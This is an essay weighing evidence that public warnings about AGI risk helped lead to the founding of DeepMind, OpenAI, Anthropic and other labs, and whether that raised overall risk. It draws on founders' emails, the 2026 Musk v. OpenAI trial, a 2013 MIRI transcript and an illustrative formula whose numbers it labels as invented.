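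Yudkowsky recalled on a podcast that he had cried alone late at night after OpenAI was created. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggested that Altman might have been trolling him. Altman's claims could be true even if he was, and two are specific enough to check. Altman said that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get its money and that he was critical to the founding of OpenAI.

A founder may know a warning without being moved by it. So few people wrote seriously about AGI before 2010 that anyone who wanted to build it would sooner or later have come across Yudkowsky, and some of his readers came for the excitement. Yudkowsky himself had set up his institute in 2000 to build superhuman AI, and only later decided that this would probably be fatal. Getting people interested in AGI is therefore not the same as frightening them. Better evidence would be a founder who gives the danger as a reason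 for starting a lab, preferably in a document from the time. (How much difference the labs made to the pace or danger of AI is a separate matter.)

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had already known Yudkowsky's ideas for years, so at least one founder knew the warnings well. They sold the company to Google in 2014.

Yudkowsky's institute ran the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, with support from the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis and Legg spoke there in 2010 and got to know Thiel, who became an early backer of DeepMind. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce the founders to their first funder. This agrees with Altman's post, but the article also repeats Altman's remark about OpenAI, so it may not be an independent source.

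It is doubtful that Thiel's investment in DeepMind counts as an effect of the warnings. Supporters of Yudkowsky's ideas paid for the conference where Thiel met Hassabis and his co-founder, who were looking for money. But an investor who thought the danger was nonsense could have met Hassabis there and made the same investment. Michelson describes a similar case, in which a Federal Reserve chairman reads his forecast in Sumerian and people react to the event without accepting what he said.

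Thiel's later opinions suggest that knowing Yudkowsky did not make him fear AI. In a lecture in September 2025, he described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and named Yudkowsky as an example, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*. These remarks don't establish what he thought in 2010. But he had funded both Yudkowsky's institute and DeepMind, and an investor who believed AGI would probably kill him would have had good reason to hesitate before funding DeepMind.

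The founders may have been more worried than their investor. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a countervailing force to Google* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote AI 2027, has said Hassabis planned to reach AGI first and then use Google's lead to get the safety right. Such a plan suggests that Hassabis took the danger seriously. However, Kokotajlo was describing DeepMind's intentions from outside the company, 15 years after its founding, and a plan for building AGI safely doesn't explain why the founders wanted to build it. There is fairly good evidence that the warnings helped DeepMind find money, but only weak evidence that they caused anyone to start it.

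### OpenAI

Elon Musk and Sam Altman both publicly warned about AI before they co-founded OpenAI. In August 2014, Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's new book on how machines might outthink people and escape their control, and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. According to *Superintelligence FAQ*, he also called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and gave $10 million for research into the danger.

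Altman was then running Y Combinator (YC), a company that funds start-ups. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post that The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023) dates to February 2015, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He explained that a machine might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, without hating them, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands.

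*Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence*, a page on the LessWrong forum, reprints a post by Altman and its sequel, in which he asked governments to regulate AI. Under his proposal, companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. After a certain checkpoint, they might have to work only on computers cut off from any network. He wanted regulation to "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys" because he thought a great deal would depend on the first superhuman system.

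These posts are the best evidence that warnings influenced Altman, because he wrote them before he had a lab to promote. But they don't show that Yudkowsky was the main influence. Altman called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject and never mentioned Yudkowsky by name, though he referred to the AI-in-a-box experiments that Yudkowsky had made famous. As late as December 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met.

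If Yudkowsky was critical to OpenAI, his influence must have come through his writing or through other people. Three of the people Altman thanked for reading drafts are possible intermediaries: Luke Muehlhauser, who was executive director of Yudkowsky's institute in 2013; Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell; and Dario Amodei ("especially Dario"). All three had spent a day arguing with Yudkowsky in October 2013.

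About three months after the posts, Altman decided that regulation would not be enough. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he proposed that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of messages made public through the later lawsuit and OpenAI's blog.

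Altman's posts and emails of 2015 contain an argument with these steps:

1. Superhuman AI could destroy humanity.
2. Nobody can stop people from building it.
3. Google will probably build it first.
4. It would be safer in the hands of a nonprofit that serves everyone.
5. So we should start that nonprofit.

The warnings supplied the first step. On its own, that step had led Musk to pay for research and Altman to ask for regulation, which is roughly what people who publish warnings hope for. The next three steps turned it into a reason to build. The second step is especially important because if AI will arrive whatever anyone does, one more project seems to add nothing to the risk, and the only question left for a founder is who gets there first. Altman gave no argument for this step in the email.

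The first step still seems necessary for OpenAI to have taken the form it did. Someone who thought AI was merely profitable might well have founded a lab in 2015, but would have had no reason to promise, as Altman did that November, that the board would have to approve releasing any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Altman had meanwhile delayed his plans for regulation, telling Musk in June that it was best to wait until the lab was under way before releasing a planned letter on the subject.

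### Fear of AI and fear of Google

A person can fear that nobody will be able to control a superhuman AI, or fear that somebody will. The first was the main subject of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's warnings. The founders of OpenAI expressed both, and after the spring of 2015 they wrote more about the second:

| Date | Writer | What he wanted to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2015 | Altman | Google building AI first |
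| 24 June 2015 | Altman | AI that does not empower individuals; an unsafe design |
| 20 November 2015 | Altman | release of technology that endangers humanity |
| 8 December 2015 | Musk, drafting the launch statement | digital intelligence concentrated in too few hands |
| 2 January 2016 | Ilya Sutskever | an unscrupulous group building unsafe AI from published research |
| 22 February 2016 | Musk | a DeepMind victory |
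| 27 April 2016 | Musk | control of AI by one company or person |

At the launch, Altman said he wanted everyone to have free access to AI and did not want "a single entity" vastly more powerful than any human, as Elektor's *OpenAI* quotes him. His remarks are ambiguous because "entity" could mean a machine or the company that owns it.

Six days after OpenAI's launch, a blogger who worried about losing control of a superintelligence complained that the founders had confused that danger with the danger of people misusing one. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) objected that people on both sides kept talking about who would "use" a superhuman intelligence, "as if it were a microwave or something". If an evil doctor managed to use one, the post argued, the proper response would be to "cry tears of joy", because any usable control over the first superintelligence was more than people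 had a right to expect.

On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court record sent Musk this essay, with a note that OpenAI's approach "may increase the risk to the world". Musk forwarded it to his co-founders, and Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour. He accurately summarised the objection that if AI improves very suddenly, and a safe version is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps reckless developers. He argued that OpenAI would become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing was the right strategy for now, partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later. This is the only warning in the early emails aimed at OpenAI itself, and the founders carried on even though they understood it.

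Musk has since given a more personal reason for founding OpenAI. He told the television host Tucker Carlson that the company exists because of his talks with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google and once a close friend, who he thought was not taking AI safety seriously enough. He gave a similar account when he testified at the trial in 2026. The *New York Times* reported that the two men quarrelled at a party. Page looked forward to a future in which many kinds of intelligence would compete and the best would win. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk later called this "the last straw".

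The *New York Times* dated the quarrel to Musk's birthday celebrations in the summer of 2015, while his biographer Walter Isaacson dated it to 2013. If the *Times* is right, the insult may have hardened Musk's resolve but can't have started the project, because Altman had already pitched the lab in May and Musk had answered "Agree on all" to a detailed plan on 24 June. If Isaacson is right, the quarrel came before Bostrom's book, and Musk was already frightened when he read it.

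The quarrel also complicates the division between the two fears. Musk says he feared an owner of Google who wouldn't mind if AI replaced people. This fear of Google depends on believing the warnings. In the emails, his fear of Google is usually simpler. "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress", he wrote in February 2016, and he said that a victory for its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be really bad news. To worry about that, one only needs to believe that AI will be very powerful. Musk may have got this belief from Bostrom too, since *Superintelligence* discusses how a single project might gain decisive power over everyone else.

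By 2017, Sutskever and co-founder Greg Brockman had the same fear about Musk. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes them on Musk's concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". They shared the concern, but thought it a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes them telling Musk that, although he had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, he had shown them during the negotiations that "absolute control is extremely important to you". A commenter on the email archive suspects that Musk would have found some fault with whoever was ahead, not just Page, because people like him want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it better than anyone else. That is speculation, but it fits the 2017 negotiations quite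 well.

### What the trial decided

Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and others of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had filed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment too late. This was the first question on the verdict form, and the jurors did not answer any others.

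The limit was three years (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

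The verdict therefore settled when Musk should have sued, but not whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Nobody asked the jury whether fear of AI was the reason for that mission, and the verdict does not prove that Musk's account of the founding is false or that Altman's is true. For the history of the founding, the case is useful mainly because it made many private emails public.

### The conversation of October 2013

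On 27 October 2013, Amodei met Yudkowsky to argue about strategy. Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was then a postdoctoral biophysicist at Stanford. Yudkowsky's institute had by then become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science, also attended. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page transcript, which it had edited and paraphrased for clarity and privacy.

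Amodei knew the warnings and doubted many of them. Yudkowsky described an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. It makes people happy while that is the only way to make them smile, then covers the world in smiley faces once it is powerful enough. Amodei called this "a very strangely written AI", because it would need a detailed understanding of what makes people happy to produce smiles in the first place, and it seemed odd to him that such a system would have such a crude goal. He also suggested that a large fraction of the AIs capable of ending the world might first make some disabling mistake about how the world works. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can work without being safe, though safety does require it to work.

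Amodei and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on the source of their disagreement when they discussed transparency. Amodei expected that people could inspect an AI's plans and reject the dangerous ones, while Yudkowsky feared that the plans would be too complicated to read. Yudkowsky conceded that if safe AI turned out to be much easier to build than he expected, it would be because this kind of transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called that the "linchpin". Anthropic has since made studying what happens inside its models a main line of research, so the argument may have influenced him.

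Three exchanges touch on whether publicity or openness could speed AI up:

- Amodei had heard Yudkowsky say that efforts to make science more honest might do harm, because they would speed up AI more than they sped up work on making it safe. Yudkowsky replied that this was a harder case to make for scientific debates, though he had lately felt ambivalent about news of growth in general.
- Muehlhauser raised the question of secrecy. Someone could use knowledge about how to build a safe AI to build an ordinary one. Yudkowsky agreed, because he thought that about 90% of the work on a safe AI would consist of building an AI to an unusually rigorous standard.
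- Yudkowsky thought that if recognised leaders in AI told politicians they needed AI to fend off terrorists, they might get a $100 million project out of it. He was less sure that anyone could explain the problem of safe AI to politicians.

The last of these is the most perceptive. Yudkowsky saw that the message "AI is powerful" would spread more easily than "AI is dangerous", and that it would attract money. He seems not to have connected this with his own warnings, which contained both messages. He chose the physicist Leo Szilard as his model of someone who warned successfully. Szilard persuaded colleagues to take nuclear chain reactions seriously and helped bring about Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in favour of a bomb.

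Nobody in the transcript suggests that a reader might believe the warnings and respond by founding a competing lab. Karnofsky instead hypothesised that people become serious and cooperate once they recognise a technology as dangerous, and he proposed checking this against historical cases. He wanted MIRI to convince machine learning researchers that the danger was real, and to persuade them to be careful and to work on the problem. According to MIRI's summary of the meeting, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it hard. Within about two years, Altman and Musk had started OpenAI in support of safety.

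Yudkowsky and Karnofsky took opposite sides in the conversation, but each offered an idea that points towards founding a lab. Yudkowsky said that civilisation didn't seem to be handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". He and his colleagues hoped to work out the theory and perhaps build the safe AI themselves. Altman made the same decision in 2015, with far more money and much less theory. Karnofsky thought that the philosophical problems would be easier to solve with more advanced AI to experiment on, in a laboratory "where you're able to poke your AI". Anyone who accepts both the danger and Karnofsky's point has a reason to want access to advanced AI, and building it is the surest way to get that access.

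### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and became its head of research. He left at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he and several former colleagues founded Anthropic. He later said the group was convinced that AI models would keep getting better as developers put more computing power into them, and that more computing power alone would not make them safe. The second belief is a warning, and people who held both might understandably want a lab of their own.

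Still, there is less evidence that the early warnings moved the founders of Anthropic than that they moved the founders of OpenAI. Amodei knew the arguments seven years before he left OpenAI and had helped Altman write about them. But by 2020 he had also built large models himself, and that experience may have frightened him more than anything Yudkowsky said. The founders may also have left because they distrusted OpenAI's management. Kokotajlo includes the departure in a chain of mistrust, in which the founders of OpenAI didn't trust Hassabis and "some split to form Anthropic". On that account, they started a new company because of the quarrel, which mattered so much to them because of the danger of AI.

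Musk and Sutskever also knew the warnings when they founded rival labs. Musk registered xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. He had been issuing warnings for nine years, but he also had a grudge against OpenAI, which he had helped to found and failed to control. Sutskever, who had answered the warning email of January 2016, set up a team at OpenAI in 2023 to work on controlling superhuman AI. He left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. Lifeboat Foundation's *What Is AI Superintelligence?* reports that he and his team raised $1 billion for it. The company's name and stated purpose come directly from the warnings, but they also help attract money and researchers, so they aren't enough to establish his motive.

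### Who tells the story, and when

Altman had something to gain from his 2023 post. People were calling OpenAI reckless, and if the field's best-known pessimist had helped to start it, he would share some of the blame. The story also makes the founding look like a response to danger, while others saw it as a bid for a market. Musk's account of Page similarly suited his lawsuit. He was accusing Altman of betraying a mission to protect humanity, so he needed the mission to have been sincere. During the case, OpenAI published its own selection of emails to support its claim that Musk left because he didn't get majority equity and full control. It also pointed out that he now runs a competitor.

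The emails of 2015 and 2016 are better evidence than any of these later accounts because their writers weren't addressing a jury or the public. But the writers still had motives. When Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015, he was asking a very rich man for help, and he knew from Musk's public statements what Musk feared. An appeal to fear of AI and of Google was the obvious pitch, whatever Altman himself believed. His blog posts from earlier that year are therefore better evidence of his beliefs, although he published them to persuade people too. Musk's $10 million gift is likewise better evidence of his own beliefs, because he paid for safety research before anyone had offered him a lab.

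Even the documents are imperfect evidence. Parties to a lawsuit chose which emails to include in the court exhibits and on OpenAI's website, and they had reasons for their choices. One reader of the archive also noticed a trivial difference between the two versions of a sentence in an email from Sutskever. Both collections contain only what the founders wrote down. Altman and Musk had conversations about AI in 2015, but no record of them survives, and Yudkowsky's name could have come up in any of them.

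Altman's claim that Yudkowsky's role was "critical" is therefore hard to confirm or refute. Arguments that Yudkowsky had helped to develop reached OpenAI's founders and were among their stated reasons for starting it, though Bostrom's book is the only work that Altman singled out at the time. It is easier to confirm that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding, but he did so through an investor he knew.

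Risk estimates played no visible part in either case. Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity but gave no probability of catastrophe, and he thought it difficult to have strong opinions about whether such AI was ten or a hundred years away. In the 62-page record of the 2013 meeting, none of the five participants gave or asked for the chance that AI would cause a disaster, although Amodei put the risk from asteroids at about one in ten million a year.

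The early OpenAI emails contain one estimate that seems to have influenced a decision, but it concerned a competitor. On 19 February 2016 Musk wrote that the probability of "DeepMind creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it might not pass 50% in two to three years, but would likely pass 10%. He added that he had found it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", and told his colleagues to redouble their efforts to recruit the best people in the world. Two days later Brockman asked him whether OpenAI should offer recruits more money. Musk replied "Let's go higher", because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

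## Whether a similar race would have happened anyway

Altman and Musk gave the danger of AI as a reason for starting OpenAI, but that alone doesn't make the warnings a mistake. The warnings did little harm if Google and others would have produced much the same race a few months later. But Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about the history of ideas about human extinction, finds it plausible that without the people who warned about AGI "there probably wouldn't be an AGI race right now at all" (*AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Salon, 2024).

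The argument that the warnings backfired needs four premises:

1. The warnings influenced the people who founded the labs.
2. Without the warnings, these labs would not have appeared when they did.
3. The labs made AI advance faster.
4. The faster advance raised the total risk.

The founders' emails and blog posts support the first premise for OpenAI, and more weakly for DeepMind. The other three premises are about what would have happened otherwise, and the argument holds only if all three are true. Someone who gives each a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all three together about a 34% chance.

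Yudkowsky accepts a good deal of this argument. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else the people involved had done mattered in comparison. He was judging the founders' decision, and did not say that his own warnings had caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to saying so in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They regard some of MIRI's effects with "ambivalence or regret", including its part in getting DeepMind funded. They also mention Yudkowsky's role in the founding of OpenAI, but only as something Altman "once claimed".

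Michael Nielsen, a scientist who wrote a well-known online book about neural networks, blamed the warnings more directly. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described Nielsen's view in a 2021 podcast interview, *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. Nielsen was talking about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He thought that one of the biggest effects of its worry about AI had been to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and to speed up AI in general. Berger did not endorse this, and he wasn't sure that the speed-up was bad, but he thought the movement had hardly faced the possibility. (His own organisation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.)

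### Who else was building AI

Companies were already competing over AI before OpenAI existed, for reasons unrelated to extinction. Google started Google Brain, its deep learning group, in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network. They then formed a company and auctioned it to Google, which bid $44 million and beat Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind. Of the four bidders, only DeepMind had any known connection with the warnings about extinction. Facebook opened an AI lab a year later. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design OpenAI used for all its GPT models.

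Competition also gave companies a reason to invest in AI, whether or not they feared it. In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed his chief executive and Bill Gates that he was very worried about Google's lead in large-scale machine learning. The next month Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI. If OpenAI hadn't existed, Microsoft would still have been behind Google and would still have had $1 billion to invest.

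The critics can reply that these companies wanted better search, translation and advertising, and that few of their researchers took AGI seriously. Researchers who did take it seriously tended to gather in labs whose founders had read the warnings. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) offers a more general reply, arguing that technologies don't arrive on a fixed schedule. The number of possible technologies grows so fast that people will never invent most of them, so it matters which ideas and institutions guide the search. This is a good argument against treating everything possible as inevitable, but it is weaker for large language models after 2017, because several rich companies already had the design, the chips and the training text.

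Nielsen's own history also complicates his case. Greg Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI, and Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic, credit his book on how neural networks learn with helping to get them into the field. Technical writing can therefore help draw future founders into AI even when it contains no warning about risk.

Zack Davis, a writer who has long followed Yudkowsky's work, asks why Yudkowsky influenced the founders of AI labs so much more than Ray Kurzweil did. His letter is reprinted in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor*. Kurzweil was better known at the time and described superhuman AI far more cheerfully. Davis thinks people in Silicon Valley found Yudkowsky's reasoning credible, whereas Kurzweil's visions reminded them of religion. If so, enthusiasm alone would not have had the same effect. But Yudkowsky may have persuaded founders that AI would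 be powerful without persuading them that it would be deadly.

Anthropic's early funding is the best evidence that a lab depended on the warnings. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky's blog posts, according to Salon. He invested in DeepMind in 2011 and led the $124 million funding round that helped Anthropic get started. He has described contacting AI companies that he thought should know the safety argument. Tallinn plainly cared about the danger, though Thiel, who offered DeepMind $1.85 million, may never have. Much of Anthropic's other early money came from rich effective altruists.

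The labs' origins were also linked. OpenAI's founders were reacting to Google and DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so delaying DeepMind by a few years might have removed the reason for founding OpenAI. Without the warnings, these three labs probably would not have appeared when they did, but large companies probably would still have raced, though perhaps later and with less talk of AGI.

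### How much faster AI advanced

OpenAI's largest technical contribution was to scale up the transformer, which Google had invented. Its models grew from 1.5 billion adjustable numbers in GPT-2 (2019) to 175 billion in GPT-3 (2020). GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing only a few examples. Within about two years, Google, DeepMind and others had trained models at least as large. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following February Microsoft had launched a chatbot in its search engine and Google had announced its own.

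In an early 2023 post excerpted in *Linkpost*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who had criticised OpenAI's launch in *Should AI Be Open?*, wrote that people worried about AI had wanted above all to avoid a race. He said OpenAI had then challenged everyone to one, doing everything "short of shooting a gun and waving a checkered flag". He noted that users of the forecasting site Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave safety researchers eight years instead of 20, though he suspected the users had overreacted. The 12-year shift can't measure OpenAI's effect, because it was a change in a forecast and the forecasters were responding to progress at every lab.

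Public chatbots would have arrived without ChatGPT. Google had built some impressive ones but kept them from the public. Meta released one in August 2022, and Character.AI, founded by two engineers who had left Google, opened its own to everyone in September, about two months before ChatGPT. Neither release pushed Google into a race, so OpenAI probably hastened the arrival of a chatbot good enough to do so.

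Alexander notes how quickly other companies matched OpenAI's language models and image generators, and concludes that nobody can keep a lead and that everyone has moved forward together. Rivals that copy a result within months had the means to produce it, but they may have tried only because OpenAI had shown that it would work, so their speed doesn't show that OpenAI was replaceable.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) worries that warnings may have sped up AI in a different way, by drawing people into alignment research whose methods then made AI easier to sell. In the mid-2010s, Paul Christiano began developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. RLHF made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots, and Nielsen thinks it was crucial to ChatGPT's success and so helped to set off the race. He believes many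 people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he says he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

Nielsen's own work contains a good reply. He calls this kind of research "market-supplied safety", because customers want AI that behaves well. When Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay in 2016, users quickly taught it racial slurs, and he thinks this failure encouraged companies to develop methods such as RLHF. If customers would have forced companies to develop a similar method anyway, Christiano and his colleagues brought the race forward by less than Nielsen suggests, and they would also deserve less credit for making the models safer.

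ChatGPT also spurred competition abroad. In early 2023, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #2* that China had caught "ChatGPT fever", but he was reassured by the obstacles its government was creating for language models. Chinese companies became serious competitors anyway.

The labs probably brought capable chatbots forward by between several months and three years. They may have brought dangerous AI forward by less, because chip factories and power stations take years to build however early the money arrives, and some early research only finds things that a larger field would soon have found. Before ChatGPT, it was not obvious that there would be any speed-up. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an early critique, acknowledged that OpenAI's and DeepMind's methods might "tap out" long before superintelligence.

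### Whether worried founders made the race safer

The simplest reason to think speed is dangerous is that it leaves less time for precautions and, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add, for society to adapt. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the same resources among more firms leads them to put less into safety and more into speed, which raises the risk. But giving every firm more resources brings AGI sooner and can raise or lower the risk, depending on market size. OpenAI's founding added both a rival and new money to the field, so the model doesn't show whether it raised the risk.

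Some people argue that going faster early can be safer. If AI research stalls while computer chips keep improving, a later breakthrough could suddenly make AI far more powerful, a problem known as *compute overhang*. Earlier systems also give safety researchers something to study and may alarm governments in time to act. Alexander replied that giving up time now makes sense only if it gains time later, if the later time is worth more, and if companies and governments then behave well, and he doubted all three. The researchers he talked to already had as much work as they could handle with existing models. He added that a company that believed in gradual release would wait for society to adapt to one model before releasing the next, whereas OpenAI planned to announce GPT-4 within months of ChatGPT.

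Other defenders of the labs assume that a race was coming anyway and argue that it matters who leads it. Without the warnings, the leaders might have been executives at Google, Facebook or Microsoft who had never thought seriously about losing control of AI. Instead, the founders of several leading labs knew the arguments and hired people to work on the problem. Even Alexander, while attacking OpenAI, welcomed its commitment to independent evaluations and its promise that, in some circumstances, it would stop competing with a rival and help it instead.

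This defence works better for DeepMind than for OpenAI. DeepMind's founders brought their concern about AI into Google, which would have been a leader anyway. By 2015, however, the leading lab already had founders who worried about AI, and OpenAI gave it a competitor. Safety researchers who joined OpenAI could have worked at DeepMind instead. A defender of OpenAI has to argue that Google would have overruled DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, or that two careful labs are safer than one.

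There is some evidence that Google did overrule Hassabis, at least about weapons. According to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* (2026), he sold DeepMind to Google on condition that there would be no military use or anything like it. The researcher Alex Turner has since resigned, and says he tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. This makes Musk's and Altman's distrust of Google look more reasonable. It also weakens the general case for worried founders, because their conditions may not last once someone else owns the company.

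Competition could also push a founder as worried about AI as Yudkowsky to build as fast as anyone else, since firms may race even at an expected loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the conditions for this a "suicide region".

### A sum with invented numbers

The warnings led to safety research and public concern as well as new labs. *Timeline of AI safety* lists several results from 2016, including the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a new research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Politicians have taken up the subject too. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*, Senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together in April 2026 to call for cooperation on AI safety.

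Some of this research might also have happened anyway. In the comments on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a sceptic argues that companies had commercial reasons to study how their models work, with or without a safety movement. The argument that other people would have built the labs also applies to the research.

The change in risk caused by the warnings, in percentage points, is then roughly

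p × (m × h − s) − b,

where

- p is the probability that the warnings made the difference to whether these labs appeared when they did;
- m is the number of months by which the labs brought dangerous AI forward;
- h is the risk added by each month of lost preparation;
- s is the risk removed by having worried founders in the lead;
- b is the risk removed by safety research and public concern that would not have existed without the warnings.

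Suppose p is 50%, m is 24 months, h is 0.1 points, s is 0.4 points and b is 0.8 points. The warnings then raised the risk by 0.5 × (2.4 − 0.4) − 0.8 = 0.2 points. The table changes one input at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Input | Starting value | Lower value | Change in risk | Higher value | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, warnings made the difference | 50% | 20% | −0.4 | 90% | +1.0 |
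| m, months gained | 24 | 6 | −0.7 | 48 | +1.4 |
| h, risk per month | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.9 | 0.5 | +5.0 |
| s, safer leaders | 0.4 | −1 | +0.9 | 3 | −1.1 |
| b, research and concern | 0.8 | 0 | +1.0 | 5 | −4.0 |

(A negative s means that the new founders were less careful than the people who would otherwise have led.)

Because the starting values nearly balance, changing any of the inputs can change the sign of the result, but h and b have by far the largest effects. The probability p can't go above 100%, and even at 100% the warnings add only 1.2 points. People who disagree about AI could easily differ by a factor of 50 over how much a month of preparation is worth.

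If b is more than 2 points, the warnings lowered the risk even if they certainly caused the labs to appear. If h is below about 0.017 points a month, having safer leaders outweighs the lost time, so the warnings lowered the risk whatever p is, and proof that they created OpenAI would count in their favour. With the other starting values, whether the warnings raised or lowered the risk depends on the history of the founding only when p is close to 40%. The answer depends more on how useful extra time would have been and how much good the warnings did than on p and m, which critics and defenders of the warnings have mostly argued about.

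Nielsen would probably object to treating all the safety research as a benefit. If he is right that much alignment work speeds up dangerous AI, part of b should be negative.

### What evidence could narrow the question

Budget records with dates would help most in estimating m. OpenAI gained less time than its critics think if Google or Microsoft approved a language model of GPT-3's size before OpenAI published its own, and more if their budgets jumped only after GPT-3 or ChatGPT. Some of these records may come out in court, as Scott's email did in the American antitrust case against Google. For DeepMind, it would help to know whether investors with no interest in AI safety offered Hassabis money in 2010.

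Other technologies could show how often companies race when nobody has warned of extinction. Google began work on driverless cars in 2009, and within seven years Uber and General Motors had rival projects, without any such warning. A promising demonstration and a large market can apparently be enough to start a race. Warnings can also stop work. Nielsen describes biologists who had been working towards mirror-image bacteria, which might evade the immune systems of most living things. Many of them published a warning and publicly gave up the work. They were warning about their own research, though, and had much less money at stake than an AI company does. Comparing more technologies with and without such warnings, matched for commercial value, would give a better estimate of p.

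People who nearly made a different choice could also help answer this question. Nielsen took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 but declined further involvement, partly because of the risk, though he thought it was probably some way off. OpenAI went ahead without him, but he was only one possible recruit. Sutskever matters more, because he left Google Brain for OpenAI. He might have stayed if OpenAI had offered no mission to protect humanity. Google would then have kept one of the strongest believers in larger neural networks, and might have built something like GPT-3 just as early, with no OpenAI to race against.

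## Whether forecasts of an AI race help to cause one

Most early warnings concerned what a superhuman machine might do. Many later forecasts concern what other people will do. Their authors expect the United States and China, or their leading companies, to race to build AGI, and expect the winner to dominate everyone else. Critics think that these forecasts help to cause the race. Their argument has four premises:

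1. Someone forecasts that a rival will race.
2. Governments or developers believe it.
3. Each speeds up in case it is true.
4. Each sees the other speeding up and takes this as proof, so the race becomes real.

An early paper on this question, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), distinguished talk of a race from an actual race and argued that both carry risks, such as cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. It acknowledged that the talk had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) warned that countries had less to fear from falling behind than from a belief in the race that led everyone to rush out unsafe AI. The Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued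 that talk of doomsday also encourages a race, because countries that imagine an all-powerful machine will compete to control it.

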